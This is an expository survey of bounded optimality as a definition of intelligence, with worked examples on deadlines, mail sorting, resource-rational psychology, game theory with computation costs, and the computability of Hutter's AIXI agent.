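Russell and Subramanian looked for a property that could define intelligence and serve as a research goal. They wanted researchers to be able to design systems that provably have the property, and they wanted it to be worth having in practice. They compared four candidates and argued that only bounded optimality meets both conditions.

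### Four candidate definitions

Perfect rationality would be worth having, but nobody can build a perfectly rational agent outside trivial environments because choosing an action takes time. An essay in the online magazine Edge gives the example of deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car. A perfectly rational bystander would decide instantly, but in practice the decision takes time and is of little use after more than a few seconds.

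Calculative rationality requires only that a program eventually return the choice that was right when it started. Designers can build such programs, but the choice may come too late to be useful, as when a bystander works out how to help a pedestrian only after the accident. Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman suggested in 1987 that designers restrict the environment until it is simple enough for calculative and perfect rationality to coincide. That would rule out chess and most other environments of interest.

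Metalevel rationality is Russell and Subramanian's interpretation of Good's Type II rationality. For each decision, the agent performs the best possible series of computations and takes the resulting action. Suppose a program has to find a factor of 10,403 and loses a little utility with every division it tries. The best series is a single division by 101, which leaves no remainder. But the program can't know that 101 is the right divisor without solving the original problem, so choosing the best computation is just as hard. Russell and Subramanian conclude that full metalevel rationality is seldom useful, because choosing computations also takes time and is often harder than choosing an action. They acknowledge that Good may have meant something else.

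A designer who expects many different numbers can still choose a sensible order for the divisions. Starting with 2 makes sense because half of all whole numbers are even, although it wastes a division on 10,403. Bounded optimality depends on the program's average result over all the numbers it may receive, so the program doesn't have to perform the best computation for each one. Russell and Subramanian argue that a definition should apply to programs because designers control them, and they generate both the computations and the actions.

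Russell later put the point more strongly in the interview *Defining Intelligence*. He argues that no notion of rational action makes sense for a bounded system, because there is no answer to what an agent should do when it can't calculate what it should do. In his view, one can only ask which configuration would do best on average. His case doesn't require a claim this strong. Dividing by 101 is still the best first step in factoring 10,403, and an observer who knows the factors can say so, even though the program can't identify that step in time.

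### Machines, programs and feasible policies

The formal definition divides an agent into an architecture and a program. The architecture, M, is the machine, and L(M) is the set of all programs it can run. At each time step t, the machine takes the program l, its internal state I and the latest observation O, and produces a new internal state and an action A:

M(l, I(t), O(t)) = (I(t+1), A(t))

The machine executes only a finite number of instructions in each step. If the program has not reached a decision by the end of a step, its action may be to do nothing. Running l on M therefore produces a policy that includes all the delays, written Agent(l, M). The policies that some program can produce on the machine form the set of feasible policies:

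Feasible(M) = {f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l in L(M)}

Suppose an environment displays a new pair of long numbers every second and the machine needs three seconds to multiply them. The policy of giving each product immediately is computable, but it is not in Feasible(M). A policy of multiplying one pair in every four and ignoring the rest may be. The same multiplication program could answer every pair on a machine ten times faster, so it would have a different policy there.

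The designer assigns a probability p(E) to each environment E that the agent might face. The value of a program is the average utility of the histories it produces:

V(l, M) = Σ p(E) × V(Agent(l, M), E), summed over all environments E

A bounded-optimal program has the highest value among the programs the machine can run:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M), over all l in L(M)

Perfect rationality uses the same average but takes the maximum over every policy, feasible or not. Restricting the maximum to programs in L(M) guarantees that the standard can be met. If the machine has finite memory, there are finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be best.

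This definition has no separate penalty for computation. The machine limits speed and memory, and slow computation lowers a program's value only if the delay leads to a worse history. In an environment that gives the same reward however late the answer arrives, a slow program loses nothing, as under Legg and Hutter's measure. Neyman's theorem on repeated games, which Russell and Subramanian consider essentially a bounded optimality result, applies to players with limited memory rather than limited speed.

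Their chess example assumes a personal computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, playing human grandmasters under tournament rules. Eight megabytes is 2²⁶ bits, or about 67 million. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so the memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of these programs do not play legal chess, but at least one has the highest expected score against the grandmasters, which makes it bounded-optimal for that machine and those opponents. Unlike the exhaustive search program, it must take the time on its clock into account.

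Russell and Subramanian wrote that they were "not yet ready to announce the identity" of this program. They turned to a much smaller problem in which they could prove which program was best.

### Three procedures and an uncertain deadline

The smaller problem allows only programs that run a fixed sequence of ready-made decision procedures. Each procedure has a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward from taking the action it selects. When a signal marks the deadline, the agent takes the action selected by the highest-quality procedure it has completed.

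If the agent knows the deadline in advance, the best program is the single highest-quality procedure that can finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second of delay lowers utility by c, the best program is the single procedure that maximizes quality minus c times running time. In both cases, running a second procedure would only waste time.

When the deadline is unknown, it can be worthwhile to run several procedures. In Russell and Subramanian's example, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. One procedure takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, another takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and a third takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7.

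If the agent runs the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one, it has no answer for the first 2 seconds, an answer worth 0.2 for the next 5, and an answer worth 0.5 for the last 3. The sequence is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

| Program | Answers ready after | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 2-second procedure | 2 s | 0.16 |
| 5-second procedure | 5 s | 0.25 |
| 7-second procedure | 7 s | 0.21 |
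| 2-second, then 5-second | 2 s, 7 s | 0.25 |
| 2-second, then 7-second | 2 s, 9 s | 0.21 |
| All three in order | 2 s, 7 s, 14 s | 0.25 |

The 7-second procedure gives the best advice but usually finishes too late. The 5-second procedure does as well alone as it does after the 2-second one, because the benefit of an early answer offsets the harm of delaying the better answer. With this kind of deadline, running a quick procedure first helps if it provides more quality per second than the procedure it delays. Here all three procedures provide 0.1 units of quality per second. If the 2-second procedure took only 1 second, running it before the 5-second procedure would raise the value from 0.25 to 0.30.

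Russell and Subramanian used performance profiles like Dean and Boddy's to compare these programs. A profile gives the quality of a program's best available answer at each moment. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment from the start to some latest time, a program's value is the average of its profile over that period. If one program's profile is never below another's, the first program is at least as good for any distribution of deadlines.

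These results depend on the signal. Without it, the agent would have to decide for itself when to act. Running the 2-second and 5-second procedures in sequence and then acting would be worth only 0.15, because the agent would act after 7 seconds and never use its early answer. Running the 5-second procedure alone would still be worth 0.25. Russell and Subramanian do not analyze this harder case, which they compare to deciding whether to publish a paper now or improve it at the risk that a rival publishes first.

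### The mail sorter

A more practical test of the method used a simulated mail sorter. The machine reads the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to the matching bin. The next letter arrives at an unpredictable time, and if the machine hasn't identified the zip code by then, it sends the current letter to a reject bin.

A real sorter of the time used one neural network. Russell and Subramanian simulated a sorter that could choose from 40, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. They assumed that a network with a running time of t seconds had an accuracy of 1 − e^(−0.9t), so a 1-second network would be right 59% of the time, a 2-second network 83%, and a 5-second network 99%.

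A program that runs all 40 networks can order them in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways. Running a worse network after a better one never helps, so the designer need only consider sequences that go from worst to best. This still leaves 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, choices of which networks to include. Russell and Subramanian's method builds a table of the best sequence ending with each network at each time, extending shorter sequences one network at a time. For 40 networks whose running times add up to 820 seconds, this takes on the order of a million steps.

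Both the best sequence and the best single network performed best at about six letters a minute, where the sequence earned about 7% more utility. Its quick networks at the start reduced the number of rejected letters, and its slower ones improved accuracy when there was time. In another test, letters arrived every 20 seconds on average, and the researchers varied how irregular the intervals were. Greater irregularity hardly affected the best sequence and increased its lead over the best single network.

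The 7% gain depends on an accuracy curve that was assumed rather than measured on real networks. Russell and Subramanian say the gain requires no extra computational resources, but storing several networks takes more memory than storing only one of them. Their proof also covers only fixed sequences. A program that first checked the handwriting and sent clear addresses to a fast network might do better, but they did not include it in their comparison. A bounded-optimal program is therefore best only among the programs that the definition allows.

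### Faster machines and doubling time limits

Strict bounded optimality is sensitive to small details. A program that wastes one instruction in a million may fail to be the best, even though the difference has no practical importance. Complexity theorists avoid this problem by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian proposed a similar relaxation called asymptotic bounded optimality.

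In the worst-case version, a program l qualifies if there is some factor k such that, for every environment complexity n above some threshold, and for every other program l′:

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

Here kM is the machine M made k times faster, or given k times more memory, and V* is the lowest value the program gets in any environment of complexity n. So the program may do worse than other programs on the same machine, as long as a fixed improvement in hardware is enough to make up the difference. Russell and Subramanian speed up the machine instead of giving the program more time because programs of this kind control their own running time. For problems where only a correct answer and the time taken to reach it matter, the definition gives the same result as the usual notion of an optimal algorithm.

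The factor k must stay the same however complex the environment becomes. An average-case version of the definition uses expected value and has no complexity threshold. If every environment in the set is a travelling-salesman problem with 25 cities and a one-second limit, a program that lists all 3 × 10²³ routes meets this version. On a machine that checks a billion routes a second, the program needs k to be about 3 × 10¹⁴ to find the shortest route in time. Russell and Subramanian anticipated such cases and wrote that they would be happy with a program that met the definition "unless k were enormous", but they did not say how large k could be.

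A program can meet the relaxed standard even if its designer didn't know the deadlines. The designer finds a good program for each time limit of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, then combines them into one program that runs them in that order. Russell and Subramanian call the combined program universal. Of the three procedures above, none fits into 1 second, the 2-second procedure is best for limits of 2 and 4 seconds, and the 7-second procedure is best for 8. The universal program therefore runs the 2-second procedure twice and then the 7-second one.

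On the original machine, this would be worth only 0.16, because the 7-second procedure would finish after 11 seconds. On a machine four times faster, the first answer is ready after 0.5 seconds and the best one after 2.75 seconds. At every possible deadline, the universal program on the faster machine has at least as good an answer as the best sequence has on the original machine, and its value is about 0.55, compared with 0.25.

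The factor of four comes from doubling the time limits. Suppose a rival program acts after t seconds. The next time limit in the doubling series is less than 2t, and all the limits up to and including that one add up to less than 4t. A machine four times faster can therefore run the programs for all of these limits within t seconds. If the programs are only asymptotically optimal for their limits, the machine must be faster still.

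The universal program also needs a way to determine when to stop. If there is a deadline, a signal at that time is enough. If each second of delay instead lowers utility by a fixed amount, the best stopping time depends on that amount, and the program can't calculate that time from the quality of its answers alone. Russell and Subramanian solve this by giving the program an aspiration level, as Simon's house seller had. The program stops at the first answer that is as good as the one the best program would have given. Someone has to calculate this level beforehand, so the construction still requires information about the time pressure, although it doesn't require a new program for each kind.

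### The choice of machine and environments

Every machine with finitely many programs has a bounded-optimal one, however simple the machine, so a bounded-optimal agent can be less successful than one that is not bounded-optimal. In the example, the 5-second procedure is bounded-optimal for the original machine and earns 0.25. The universal program earns 0.55 on the faster machine but is not bounded-optimal there, because running the 7-second procedure alone would earn 0.58.

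This is reasonable if bounded optimality is a goal for programmers, who usually have to work with the machine they are given. It is less suitable as a measure of a system's intelligence. Ranking systems by the value V(l, M) instead would put the faster machine ahead, but part of its score would then come from its hardware. In Russell and Subramanian's framework, one can separate the program's contribution from the hardware's by comparing V(l, M) with the best value available on the same machine, but nobody knows that best value for chess.

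The best program also depends on the environments the designer expects. The 5-second procedure is one of the best programs if deadlines fall between 0 and 10 seconds, but if they fall between 0 and 4 seconds, it never finishes and earns nothing. A program that runs the 2-second procedure first and then the 5-second one has the same value under the original assumption, and still earns 0.10 with the shorter deadlines. Under the definition, the two programs are equally good, so a designer who is unsure of the distribution needs a further reason to prefer the safer one. Including the shorter deadlines in p(E) would provide that reason, but the designer would still have to decide how probable they are.

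Russell and Subramanian leave the set of environments and their probabilities to the designer, so two designers can agree on the definition and the machine and still disagree about which program is best. If a designer expects only one situation, the best program may print a stored answer. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids such narrow targets by including every computable environment, but the weights it gives them depend on the choice of reference machine.

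### Finding the program

Knowing that a best program exists does not help anyone find it. Trying every program that fits into 8 megabytes would take far more computation than searching every line of play in chess, which is already infeasible. The definition also leaves out the work of finding the program, so a program counts the same whether its designers took an afternoon or a century to find it.

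Bounded optimality ends the regress of deciding how to decide by moving the search outside the agent, as a stored policy does. A designer can take a million steps to arrange a mail sorter's networks and then use the result for years.

A designer can leave part of the work to a learning algorithm. Russell and Subramanian considered one that learns a decision procedure for each running time and estimates the quality of each procedure from examples. They proved that, with high probability, the resulting program's value is at most ε + 2ε_q below that of the best program, where ε bounds the errors in the learned procedures and ε_q bounds the errors in the quality estimates. ε_q is doubled because the estimate may be too high for the chosen program and too low for the rejected one.

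The guarantee requires a restricted class of procedures that an algorithm can learn reliably, and the learning takes place outside the agent. Russell and Subramanian left open what happens when an agent learns while it acts. They expected that an agent with too little memory for one lasting program would have to keep rewriting its program as each version became obsolete.

Russell has since distinguished between constructing a program offline, where a separate process searches for it and the time this takes does not count, and constructing it online, where the agent does the searching. The definition accounts for online search because time spent looking for a better program delays the agent's actions. But the agent then needs a program for that search, which a designer or some earlier process must have supplied. In 2016, Russell still considered bounded optimality closer to the informal idea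 of intelligence than the other candidates.

In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell also suggests using a single program, based on the metareasoning he had developed with Wefald, instead of designing a new one for every task. Engineers need different search algorithms for two-player games, three-player games and games with dice, whereas people learn all of these games without an engineer's help. Russell reports very good results from the program in games, but these do not show that it is bounded-optimal. In their 1995 paper, Russell and Subramanian wrote that there was no reason to suppose the approximations used in metareasoning were optimal in any sense.

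They were also cautious about the wider project. They had proved results only for very simple agents, and thought strict bounded optimality would probably be difficult to achieve among a larger range of programs. They hoped that if bounded optimality failed as a foundation for AI, its failure would at least lead to a better one.

### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists have used bounded optimality to explain human thinking. Lieder (2020) redefines human rationality as using the cognitive strategies that make the best use of the mind's limited resources. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, replace the machine with a brain and the set of programs with the set of biologically feasible minds. The best mind is the one with the highest expected utility over a lifetime.

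Nobody can calculate that, so they divide life into episodes and look for the best heuristic, or simple strategy, for each kind of decision:

h* = argmax (E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the time and mental resources used])

The maximum is over the heuristics the brain can execute. The brain has limited time and attention over a lifetime, and whatever it uses on one decision is unavailable for later ones. The formula therefore subtracts a penalty within each episode for the time and attention used.

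Stigler's theory of search also weighs a better result against the resources needed to get it, but Lieder and Griffiths point to two differences from their own theory. Stigler counted the resources used to gather information, for example by visiting shops, while they also count those used to think about it. Stigler's buyer also has to solve the optimisation problem, whereas Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, childhood development and learning have usually solved it already, so a shopper can follow a simple rule without knowing why it works.

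On this account, evolution and learning carry out the search, but they have limits too. Lieder and Griffiths therefore do not expect people's heuristics to be perfect. In another version of their formula, they average over the environments that are plausible given a person's experience and evolutionary history, instead of assuming that the mind has adapted to the true environment.

To apply the theory, researchers describe the problem a mental ability has to solve, list the operations the mind might use and the time and effort each takes, calculate the best strategy, and compare it with people's behaviour. If the two differ, the researchers revise their description of the problem or of the mind's limits and repeat the comparison. In one line of planning research, people scored about 86% of the maximum on a measure that balances the quality of decisions against the time they took. They chose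 the same planning steps as the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time, so people can come fairly close to the best score using different steps.

Being able to revise the assumed limits is also a weakness. With enough freedom to choose the mind's operations and the resources each one uses, researchers could make many kinds of mistake look like the best use of limited resources. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell says that such reinterpretations of human error work "if you make enough assumptions". He adds that much of human behaviour results from evolutionary accident, and that nobody should assume nature has found the best way to configure a brain. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. They present their approach as a method for generating hypotheses, not as a complete theory of the mind or a new standard for judging people.

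Predictions are better evidence when researchers derive them before observing the behaviour. One research group used a computer to find the best strategies for choosing between bets whose payoffs were hidden until the participant clicked on them. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more probable than the rest, the program produced a strategy that researchers had not described before. A participant using it checks only the payoffs for the most probable outcome, and chooses the first bet whose payoff is high enough. In a later experiment, people used this strategy specifically in the situations where it is optimal.

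Explanations of known errors are harder to assess. Lieder and Griffiths report a calculation by Edward Vul and colleagues that could explain the experiments Simon cited, in which X appeared 70% of the time and subjects guessed X at that same rate instead of always guessing it. If people decide by mentally simulating the outcome, running one simulation per decision produces this pattern. Running one simulation also earns the most reward per unit of time when acting takes no more than three times as long as simulating.

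Suppose each simulation takes 1 second and each guess takes another 3 seconds. With one simulation per guess, a subject is right 58% of the time, or 8.7 times a minute. Three simulations followed by a majority vote raise the accuracy to 61% but lower the rate to 6.1 correct guesses a minute. But a subject who remembered that X was more common and always guessed it would need no simulations and would be right 14 times a minute. Guessing in proportion to the frequencies is therefore optimal only among strategies that simulate before every guess, and experimenters would have to show separately that people are limited to such strategies.

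## Games in which computation costs something

A bounded-optimal program is the best one for environments whose probabilities the designer has specified. Those probabilities are hard to specify when the environment contains other agents whose designers also want the best program, because each designer's best choice depends on what the others choose. Game theorists instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

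Game theorists also use both caps on computation and charges for it. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) traces the caps to Neyman's 1985 theorem and the charges to a 1986 paper by Ariel Rubinstein. Neyman and Rubinstein both studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Counting to the last round

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, use these payoffs:

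| Player's own move | Payoff if the other cooperates | Payoff if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | −5 |
| Defect | 5 | −3 |

A player gets 2 more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so both defect and get −3, although both could have had 3 by cooperating. Repeating the game ten times does not help if the players know when it will end. In round ten there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect. Nothing they do in round nine can then affect round ten, so they defect in round nine as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each ends with −30, compared with 30 if both had cooperated throughout. In experiments, people quite often cooperate for the whole game.

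Tit-for-tat is a simple strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It did very well in tournaments between computer programs. The best reply to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, but a player has to count rounds to do this.

A finite automaton is a simple model of a computer with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the other player's move determines the next state. Tit-for-tat needs one state for cooperating and one for defecting. An automaton that plays against tit-for-tat and defects only in round ten needs ten states, because tit-for-tat cooperates in every round up to then, so its moves don't show how many rounds have passed.

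| Strategy against tit-for-tat | Total over ten rounds | States needed |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | −22 | 1 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 2 |
| Defect in rounds nine and ten | 26 | 9 |
| Defect in round ten only | 32 | 10 |

### Neyman's cap

If both players are automata with at least two states but fewer states than there are rounds, neither can count to the last round, and cooperation becomes an equilibrium. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) presents Neyman's result in this form. His theorem also covers automata with far more states than they need to count the rounds.

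Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* restates the theorem for a game of T rounds in which players may choose their automata at random. For any positive whole number k, if T is large enough and the limit on each automaton's number of states is between T^(1/k) and T^k, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff for mutual cooperation. If k is 2, for example, both players can average at least 2.5 per round in a long enough game, even when they are allowed as many as T² states.

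The equilibrium works by using up the players' memory. They make random moves for a while and have to remember them, which takes many states. Halpern and Pass object that such strategies are too complex to explain why people cooperate. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that any noise will break an arrangement that takes all of a machine's computing power to follow.

The cap also has to be low enough to change the equilibria. An automaton with a state for every possible history of the other player's moves can follow any strategy. For 100 rounds, that takes about 10³⁰ states. Neyman shows that if the cap grows exponentially with the number of rounds, at a fast enough rate, the equilibria are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both players defect in every round.

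### Rubinstein's charge

Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a prisoner's dilemma repeated forever. In each round, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and the other gets −1. Each player also loses a small amount per round for every state in their automaton, whether or not they use that state. The loss is so small that it affects a player's choice only between automata that earn the same average payoff.

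Two tit-for-tat players never use their defecting states, so each can save a fee by removing that state and always cooperating. But the other player can then defect without punishment. Rubinstein proves that permanent mutual cooperation cannot be a solution if, at every stage of the game, each player must be content to keep the same automaton. A threat survives only if the states that carry it out are also used in normal play. Rubinstein compares this to the way institutions and human abilities decay without regular use. The players can still take turns defecting while the other cooperates, which gives each an average payoff of 1.

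Cooperation can return if players have to keep the automata they chose at the start. Suppose each automaton starts by defecting, cooperates once it has seen the other defect, and goes back to defecting if the other defects again. Two such automata defect once and then cooperate forever, so both states are used. Against this automaton, a player who always defects averages only 1.5 and one who always cooperates averages −1, so neither player can use fewer states without lowering their payoff. After the first round, both would like to drop the defecting state, so Rubinstein's stricter condition excludes this pair.

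*The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) analyses the version without the stricter condition and finds that the charge still rules out many payoffs that are possible in the ordinary repeated game. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) proves that the full range of payoffs is possible again if players are charged for memory and can choose their automata at random.

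Limited computation can therefore hinder or help cooperation. Mutual cooperation is a possible equilibrium in an endless game, but Rubinstein's charge removes it. When the game has a known end, players with unlimited computation cannot sustain mutual cooperation in equilibrium, and Neyman's cap makes something close to it possible.

### Paying to run a program

Halpern and Pass let each player choose a Turing machine, and give each machine a complexity that can vary with the input. Complexity can represent running time, memory or program length. A player's utility depends on the moves and on the complexity of the machines, so a player may prefer a quick program to a slower one that gives better answers.

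In one version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, only machines that use memory incur a penalty. Tit-for-tat incurs none, because the player receives the other's last move as an input and doesn't have to store it. Defecting in the last round gains 2 but requires memory to count the rounds, so if the penalty is more than 2, tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself. A player without memory can't expect to gain by defecting at random, because it is at least as likely to defect too early, and lose more than 2, as to defect first in the last round.

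If players discount later rewards, a much smaller charge is enough. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, defecting in the last round gains about 0.70 in a ten-round game and about 0.00005 in a 100-round game. Halpern and Pass suggest testing the explanation by showing players how many rounds remain. If the players then behave differently, remembering the round number was probably a burden.

The explanation depends on what each model penalizes. Rubinstein penalizes a player for both of tit-for-tat's states, while Halpern and Pass impose no penalty for using the same strategy.

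Halpern and Pass's simplest example has only one player, who sees a random odd number n bits long and has to say whether it is prime. A correct answer pays $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing pays $1. If computation is free, the player should always work out the answer, however long the number. If computation has a cost, the player should work out the answer only when doing so costs less than $1. As the number grows, the cost eventually exceeds $1, and they expect most people to pass.

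The player could also avoid the computation by saying "composite" every time, which beats passing if it is right more than 99.9% of the time. About 3% of odd 100-bit numbers are prime, so this guess would lose about $27 on average. But primes become rarer as numbers get longer, and beyond roughly 2,900 bits always saying "composite" is better than passing. The best program therefore depends on the distribution of numbers as well as the cost of testing them.

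The best program also depends on whether the player chooses it before or after seeing the number. For any particular number, the best program just prints the right answer, but the player doesn't know what that answer is. Halpern and Pass point out that in ordinary games, a strategy that is best on average is also best given whatever the player has learned, but this can fail when computation reduces the player's payoff.

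When a player's payoff depends on how much computation they use, information that would otherwise seem worthless can also have value. Halpern and Pass imagine a secret number in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits reveals nothing about the secret, so they have no value under the usual calculation. But they reduce the number of combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million. At one per second, trying them all would take 12 days instead of 35,000 years.

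### Decisions with a handful of states

Halpern, Pass and Seeman apply both the charge and the cap to a single agent. They use the charge to explain why people give too much weight to first impressions. If reading each piece of evidence takes effort, a person should stop reading once another piece is unlikely to change the decision, and so will miss any later evidence.

The same reasoning can explain why two people who are offered the same evidence reach opposite beliefs. Suppose two jurors each stop listening when one side leads by two pieces of evidence. One starts out neutral, and the other leans towards innocence by the equivalent of one piece. The first piece of evidence favours innocence and the next three favour guilt. The leaning juror stops after the first piece and decides on innocence, while the neutral juror hears all four and decides on guilt. Halpern and colleagues also report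 that the cost of computation can explain status quo bias, people's tendency to stick with what they already have.

An automaton with a limited number of states can show similar biases even if computation doesn't reduce its utility. In a model by Andrea Wilson, the states form a line from confidence that the world is good to confidence that it is bad. The best automaton rarely leaves either end once it gets there, so the order in which it sees the evidence affects its decision.

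Halpern and colleagues' own automaton deals with a changing world. In each round, the agent chooses either a safe action with a payoff of 0 or a risky one with a payoff of 1 when conditions are good and −1 when they are bad. Conditions switch with probability 0.001 per round. The agent never sees its payoff, and it gets one of four signals about the conditions only when it chooses the risky action.

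In one state, the automaton plays safe but occasionally tries the risky action. In every other state, it takes the risk. It moves up a state after the most encouraging of the four signals, moves down a state after the most discouraging, and otherwise stays where it is. An agent that always knew the conditions would average 0.5, because they are good half the time. The automaton averages more than 0.4 with five states and more than 0.15 with two, compared with 0 for acting at random. The researchers chose the best rate of trying the risky action for each number of states, so part of the search took place outside the automaton.

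They also note that the automaton resembles the model that best predicted people's choices in a contest with similar tasks. Both mostly repeat the last action, sometimes explore, and rely on a few recent observations.

These explanations are plausible but easy to construct. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that a suitable choice of charges can make any computable strategy the best one. They reply that people do keep strategies they know are not optimal, because switching takes effort. The account of first impressions also includes a charge for reading evidence, so Stigler's theory of search, which charges for information but not for thinking, could make much the same prediction.

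### When no program is a stable choice

In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. Halpern and Pass subtract 1 from a player's payoff for using a program with a fixed move and 2 for using one that randomises. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move wins at least as much on average as randomising and has less subtracted, so neither player randomises. But if both players use fixed moves, at least one can gain by switching, so the game has no equilibrium.

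A game can lack an exact equilibrium even if randomness carries no direct penalty. Suppose the first 10,000 steps of computation are free and the only source of chance is a fair coin. A player could toss it twice, play rock after two heads, paper after heads then tails, scissors after tails then heads, and try again after two tails. But every attempt might fail, and no program with a fixed limit on its tosses can give each move a probability of exactly one third. This game also has no exact equilibrium, but if both players use this method and play rock after 10,000 tails, neither could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy. Halpern and Pass prove that an exact equilibrium exists if randomising is free and the players choose from a finite set of deterministic programs with a finite set of possible inputs.

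When a stable choice exists, it may not be unique. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma with a charge for memory, tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself, and so is always defecting. Tit-for-tat earns 30 against another tit-for-tat player. Against a player who always defects, tit-for-tat earns −32 and always defecting earns −30. Against a player who always cooperates, tit-for-tat earns 30 and always defecting earns 50.

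The opponent's computing capacity matters too. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. If one player's automaton has n states, an opponent with enough states can learn to predict it and win almost every round in the long run. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) puts the threshold near 2ⁿ states for a game like this. An automaton with 50 states is therefore fairly safe against an opponent with a million states, but not against one with many more than 10¹⁵.

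A definition of intelligence based on the best program must therefore specify the other agents' programs, or at least the probability of each. Russell and Subramanian's definition can do this by treating the other agents as part of the environment. But if those agents change their programs in response, the probabilities may never settle, as in rock-paper-scissors when randomising lowers a player's score.

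Finding an equilibrium also takes computation, but neither Rubinstein's model nor Halpern and Pass's counts this computation against the players. Halpern and Pass assume that players know the best machine from experience or analysis. They suggest a model in which a player starts with a few familiar programs, including one that searches for others, and decides when to stop searching and act.

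## Hutter's time-limited agent and Orseau and Ring's embedded agent

Halpern and Pass suggested a player that searches for better programs while it plays. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, had already described an extreme version, AIXItl, which runs a huge collection of programs in every cycle and acts on the most promising result. He designed it as a computable substitute for AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, instead had the environment itself run the agent's program, and defined the best agent as the best program to start with.

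### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it uses a weighted mixture of every environment that a program can describe. The weight w(ν) of an environment ν shrinks as its shortest program gets longer. The mixture, written ξ, is:

ξ = Σ w(ν) × ν, summed over all environments ν

After a history h, AIXI takes the action with the highest expected future reward according to this mixture, assuming that its later actions will also be the best available:

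AIXI(h) = argmax V*(h, a), over all actions a

Calculating V*(h, a) means averaging over every observation and reward that might follow a, choosing the best next action in each case, averaging over what might follow that, and so on until the agent's lifetime ends. If the lifetime is infinite, AIXI discounts later rewards.

Suppose only two environments fit the history so far, and one has a program two bits shorter than the other's. The environment with the shorter program has four times the weight, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. In both environments, pressing a left button gives a reward of 0.5 per cycle. Pressing a right button gives 0 in the more probable environment and 1 in the other. With one cycle remaining, AIXI presses left, because the expected reward for pressing right is only 0.2. With ten cycles remaining, pressing left every time gives a total of 5. Pressing right once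 reveals the environment, and AIXI can then press the better button for the other nine cycles, for an expected total of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 9 × 0.5 = 5.6. AIXI therefore explores when it has enough time left to use what it learns, and needs no separate rule for exploration.

Hutter points out that unlimited computing power would make chess trivial but would not by itself solve driving a car, which is hard even to define precisely as a problem. He offers AIXI as a mathematical definition of the whole problem of AI. The definition takes the maximum over all policies and sets no limit on computation.

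### Approximating AIXI

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no program computes AIXI, whichever reference machine sets the weights. Suppose a program did compute AIXI's actions. An environment could then run this program, give no reward while the agent's actions match the program's, and give a reward of 1 in every cycle after the first mismatch. This environment is computable, so it has some weight in the mixture, say 2^(−50). AIXI would receive no reward in it and learn to expect almost none. But once AIXI's expected value fell below 2^(−50) of the maximum, a different action would be better, because the mixture gives at least that much probability to an environment that rewards any deviation forever. AIXI would have to depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

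Programs can still approximate some uncomputable quantities. A quantity is limit computable if a program can produce a series of answers that converges on it, even if nobody can tell how close the latest answer is. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, because otherwise it could not guide practical research. They conclude, for two reasons, that AIXI as originally defined is not limit computable.

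One problem is that two actions can tie for best. With four cycles left in the two-button example, pressing left every time and trying the right button first are both worth exactly 2. A program that approximates the two values might rank the left button higher after a million steps and the right button higher after two million, and keep switching forever. Both choices are optimal, but establishing that two values are exactly equal is harder than finding the larger of two unequal ones. In 2003, Hutter wrote that approximate choices eventually settle on AIXI's action. With a finite lifetime, this is true if one action is strictly best, but it can fail if there is a tie.

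The other problem is that some programs in the mixture eventually stop producing observations, which ends the environment. The original formula for an infinite lifetime counts rewards only in histories that continue forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives 0.01 and leads to an endless future without rewards. An agent using the original formula chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter proved that, for some reference machines, this formula makes it impossible to approximate even a policy that stays within a certain fixed error of the best.

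They solve this by counting every reward the agent receives and accepting any policy within a fixed error of the best. This version of AIXI is limit computable. The error can also shrink over time, so the restriction matters little in theory. But limit computability is a weak guarantee for an agent that has to act, because the approximating program never signals that its answer is good enough.

### Choosing among programs that rate themselves

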